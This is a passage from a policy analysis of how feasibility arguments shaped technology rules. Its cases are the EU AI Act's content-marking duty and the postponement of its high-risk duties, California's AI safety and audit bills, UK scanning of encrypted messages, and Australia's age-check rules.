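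The threshold model shows why a feasibility clause appeals to an undecided government. The government in the earlier example refused a training cap because it put the cap's chance of working at 0.3, its benefit at 100 and its cost at 40. Suppose a clause releases companies from the cap if it proves unworkable, so that the loss from failure is only 10. The expected gain is then 0.3 × (100 − 40) − 0.7 × 10, or 11, and the government adopts the cap without waiting for a prototype. But the clause also gives companies a reason to make the cap look unworkable. If they could lower the government's estimate of its chance of success to 0.1, the government would expect to lose 3 by adopting the cap and would do better to refuse.

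### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires, without qualification, that a system's output carry a machine-readable mark and be detectable as artificial. The marking technology must also work dependably, be hard to defeat and be compatible with other systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". That judgement allows for the type of content, the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A company can therefore argue about how good its mark has to be, but it cannot leave its content unmarked on the grounds that no perfect mark exists.

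According to Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, official guidelines from July 2026 confirm that a mark nobody can detect does not comply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* describes some exceptions, including source code and standard editing.

The law does not say which techniques are good enough, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sorts them by how well they work and specifies what companies that sign it must do with each.

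| Technique | State in June 2026 | What signatories must do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata, a tamper-evident note attached to a file | Shared standards exist | Use it wherever the file format allows |
| Hidden watermark in images, sound and video | Available, but without a shared way to find the right detector | Use it now, and make detectors work together by 2 February 2027 |
| Hidden watermark in plain text | Available, but less reliable | Use it in text over 200 tokens (words or parts of words); detectors may be for experts only |
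| Detecting AI content that carries no mark | Not mature enough | Nothing; it is optional |

Most content needs both metadata and a watermark, because neither is sufficient alone. A screenshot, for instance, does not preserve the metadata. Companies must also test whether their marks survive cropping, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back.

The earlier watermark example shows why detection is harder in short text. A detector that required at least 240 favoured words in a 400-word passage would almost never flag a human writer, and would flag about half of the model's passages. In a 200-word passage, it would need to require at least 128 favoured words to protect human writers about as well, and would then flag only about one in seven of the model's passages. A teacher who used it on passages this short would miss most of the AI-written work, and might wrongly assume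 that people wrote everything it didn't flag.

Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the official guidelines list watermarks as just one possible technique and do not prescribe several layers of marking, while the code requires signatories to use both metadata and watermarks. But Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) predicts that the code will become an important reference point for showing compliance. A company that has not signed will find it hard to call a technique infeasible when its competitors have promised to use it.

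Better technology can therefore make the duty stricter without a new vote. For example, companies may restrict their text detectors to experts, but only until more reliable detectors become the state of the art. This could produce the ratchet effect, since a company that builds a better detector may raise the standard it has to meet.

The duty also gives a company like OpenAI less to lose by marking its text, because its competitors in Europe now have to mark theirs too. OpenAI had held back a working text watermark partly because users might dislike it. Systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so there is little evidence yet of how well the marks work in practice.

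### Postponing the high-risk rules

The AI Act holds providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or control the safety of a medical device, to stricter requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The law states these requirements in general terms and relies on technical standards to make them testable. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply.

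Those standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. The regulation gives as reasons the delays in standards, guidance and setting up national authorities, and says that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs.

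The heads of more than 40 European companies had also asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the separate duties on general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said then that there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed one for the high-risk duties.

The Commission had a reason for postponement besides the companies' request. In June 2025, before the companies' letter, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that postponement was possible if standards were not ready. The Commission went ahead with the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, three weeks after publishing a code of practice for them. It had proposed giving existing systems six extra months to start marking content, but the final law gave them four. If industry pressure were the whole explanation,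 the duties on general-purpose models would probably have been postponed too.

Differences in political influence confound this comparison. The duties on general-purpose models fall on a few companies, many of them American. The high-risk duties affect banks, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe, which have more influence with governments there.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) also had aims beyond allowing time to finish the standards. It presents the changes as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce the burden on business, and estimates savings of €297 million to €433 million. It also weakens a duty to train staff in using AI, which did not depend on the missing standards. The Commission did no impact assessment, saying there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare, although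 it could have compared a shorter delay with a longer one.

Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have started a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support was ready, or on a final date if that never happened. The final law has only fixed dates, which seems generous to industry because the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready early. Fixed dates also stop a company that dislikes the duties from postponing them by slowing work on the standards, which companies' engineers help to write.

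Public bodies were responsible for much of what was missing. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, its second missed deadline, and that several member states had not yet chosen their enforcement bodies. No prototype from outside government could have fixed these delays. The missing standards probably explain why the EU delayed these duties and not others. Industry pressure may better explain why it chose a long delay instead of a short one with lenient enforcement.

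Legislators also moved quickly in the same regulation, adding a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed this ban in November 2025. A provider whose system was not intended for this can still break the ban if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Companies' obligations again depend on the state of the art, but this time legislators did not wait for a technical standard.

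### California's veto and its later laws

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and have an outside auditor check their compliance each year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster.

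Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered the wrong models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a risky setting, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities, which would provide evidence about which models are dangerous but not about whether auditors could do their job. Large AI companies had also lobbied against the bill, and an audit pilot would not have addressed his objections or theirs.

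A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already shown before the 2024 veto that disclosing safety protocols was workable. The burden on companies was a more important difference between the bills, since SB 53 did not require outside audits.

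SB 813, one of the two audit laws Newsom signed in September 2026, brought back outside assessment. Under the final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must show they have the expertise and independence to assess AI risks, and must propose the tests and measurements they would use. The agency must also bring together safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards, and must report their findings to the legislature.

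The legislators do not appear to have relied on a pilot, and the law mentions none. METR had already assessed some companies' internal models, but its employee-level access at Anthropic began only in October. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney cites the recommendation of the governor's expert panel, recent news about the danger of powerful AI systems, and Washington's failure to act. Newsom, in a statement quoted in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), also stressed the technology's scale and potential consequences.

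California did not need proof of feasibility because SB 813 requires little of developers, since audits remain voluntary. If somebody sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a company cannot be sure how much an audit would protect it. The state senate approved the final version of the bill by 37 votes to 0.

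SB 1047 would have required audits before the state had a way to recognise a competent auditor. SB 813 sets up that process first, so it could demonstrate that audits are feasible. If enough auditors qualify and their work finds real problems, a later legislature will have better grounds for making audits compulsory. But if only careful companies volunteer, the results will have the same weakness as other pilots with willing participants.

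### Scanning encrypted messages in Britain

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company that carries it cannot. The UK's Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. While the bill was before Parliament, WhatsApp and Signal said they would not weaken their encryption to comply, and Signal threatened to leave the UK.

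In September 2023, shortly before the bill passed, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue such an order only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Some campaigners took this as a retreat. The government said its policy had not changed, and it kept the power in the bill.

"Technically feasible" was ambiguous here. In one sense scanning was already possible, because software on a phone can compare a picture with known abuse images before encrypting it. Critics objected that any such software defeats the purpose of encryption and that a government could later use it to look for other material. Prototypes existed before the minister's statement. The government had funded five from 2021, and the academics who evaluated them raised serious privacy concerns. The prototypes did not settle the dispute, because better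 detection would not have addressed the critics' main objection.

Accuracy is also a problem. A scanner that wrongly flagged one innocent picture in a million would flag 1,000 a day on a service that carries a billion pictures a day, and somebody would have to look at them. An accuracy standard can limit that number, but it cannot settle how much privacy people should give up.

Ofcom began consulting on accuracy standards in December 2024 and had not ordered any service to scan messages by the end of 2025. But companies cannot rely indefinitely on the lack of a suitable tool, because the Act also lets Ofcom order a service to use its best endeavours to develop or find one.

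The government has taken a firmer line on encryption under a different law. In early 2025, newspapers reported that it had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users. That law also requires ministers to consider technical feasibility, but feasibility was not an obstacle because Apple could stop offering the feature.

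### Age checks in Australia

In August 2023, the Australian government declined to require age checks for online pornography. It said that the technology was immature and that every method had problems with privacy, security, effectiveness or implementation. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, had recommended a pilot, but the government did not fund one until May 2024.

By then, parents' groups and newspapers were campaigning for a minimum age for social media, and state governments had begun to prepare their own laws. In November 2024, the national parliament banned children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms, about a week after the government introduced the bill. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had asked legislators to wait for the results of the age-check trial.

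The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. It does not name a technology, but it forbids platforms from making government identity documents the only way to prove age. It gave platforms a year to prepare. Legislators therefore needed to know only that platforms could do something useful by the deadline, not which method worked best.

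The trial's final report came out at the end of August 2025, nine months after the vote. It concluded that age checks could be private, efficient and effective, but that no single method suited every situation. Estimating age from a face was least reliable for people close to the age limit, where accuracy matters most for applying the law.

The report came out after the vote, so it cannot have caused it. Knowing that a trial was under way may have reassured some legislators, and the results probably helped eSafety decide what steps were reasonable. But the clearest change between 2023 and 2024 was in political demand. In the threshold model, the government's expected benefit from acting had risen enough for it to accept more uncertainty about whether the rule would work.

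The two decisions concerned different services, and the government may have thought checking ages was easier on social media, but it did not wait for the trial's results. Industry codes also require age checks for pornography from March 2026. The regulator approved them shortly after the trial's report, so the trial may have removed an objection by showing that the checks were feasible. But the government had asked for new codes in 2023, when it called the technology immature, and drafting began before the trial.

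The social media ban took effect on 10 December 2025. In January 2026, the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure shows that platforms could act on a large scale, but it does not measure how many children kept an account or opened another.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Had anyone shown feasibility? | Adopted? | Main reason officials gave |
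|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty, 2024 | Partly; text was harder to mark | Yes, with a feasibility clause | People need to recognise AI-generated content |
| EU high-risk duties, 2024 | No; standards did not exist | Yes, then postponed in 2026 | For the delay: late standards and authorities, and higher costs |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Partly; developers already had safety plans | No, vetoed | It covered the wrong models |
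| California SB 813, 2026 | No pilot cited | Yes, but voluntary for companies | Expert advice, danger and federal inaction |
| UK message scanning, 2023 | No; prototypes left privacy concerns | Power adopted, but unused by the end of 2025 | Technology must first be feasible and accurate |
| Australian age checks for pornography, 2023 | No | No; industry codes followed | The technology was immature |
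| Australian social media ban, 2024 | Not yet; the trial was unfinished | Yes | Protecting children |

This section includes only cases in which officials or companies argued publicly about whether a rule would work, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a demonstration leads to adoption. It leaves out laws that passed or failed without such an argument, and rules that officials quietly dropped because they seemed impossible.

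Even a few cases can disprove a general claim. Australia's ban shows that a government can pass a demanding rule before its own trial is complete. SB 1047 shows that a governor can reject a bill for reasons that proof of feasibility would not address. The EU's high-risk duties show that feasibility still matters after a rule becomes law, because missing tools can delay it.

### Who decides what is feasible

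The effect of a feasibility clause depends on when someone has to apply it. The first requirement of the Chip Security Act is tied to the date of enactment. The EU's marking duty refers to the state of the art, which changes, and under the British law feasibility comes up each time Ofcom considers an order. A demonstration that comes too late to affect a vote can therefore still affect what companies have to do under the EU and British laws.

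Who has to produce the evidence also matters. In the EU, signatories must test their marks before they release a system and give the authorities their documentation on request. In Britain, Ofcom cannot order a service to use a scanner until one has met the accuracy standards. A company that opposes scanning therefore has little reason to help develop an accurate scanner, unless Ofcom orders it to try. A similar question arose over car emissions in the 1970s, when a court made the regulator defend its prediction that carmakers could comply.

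A clause that counts cost as part of feasibility leaves more to dispute. The EU's marking duty includes cost, so companies don't have to buy an extremely expensive system for a small improvement. But companies may exaggerate their costs. An authority can check their claims against the prices independent suppliers charge or what a smaller competitor already spends.
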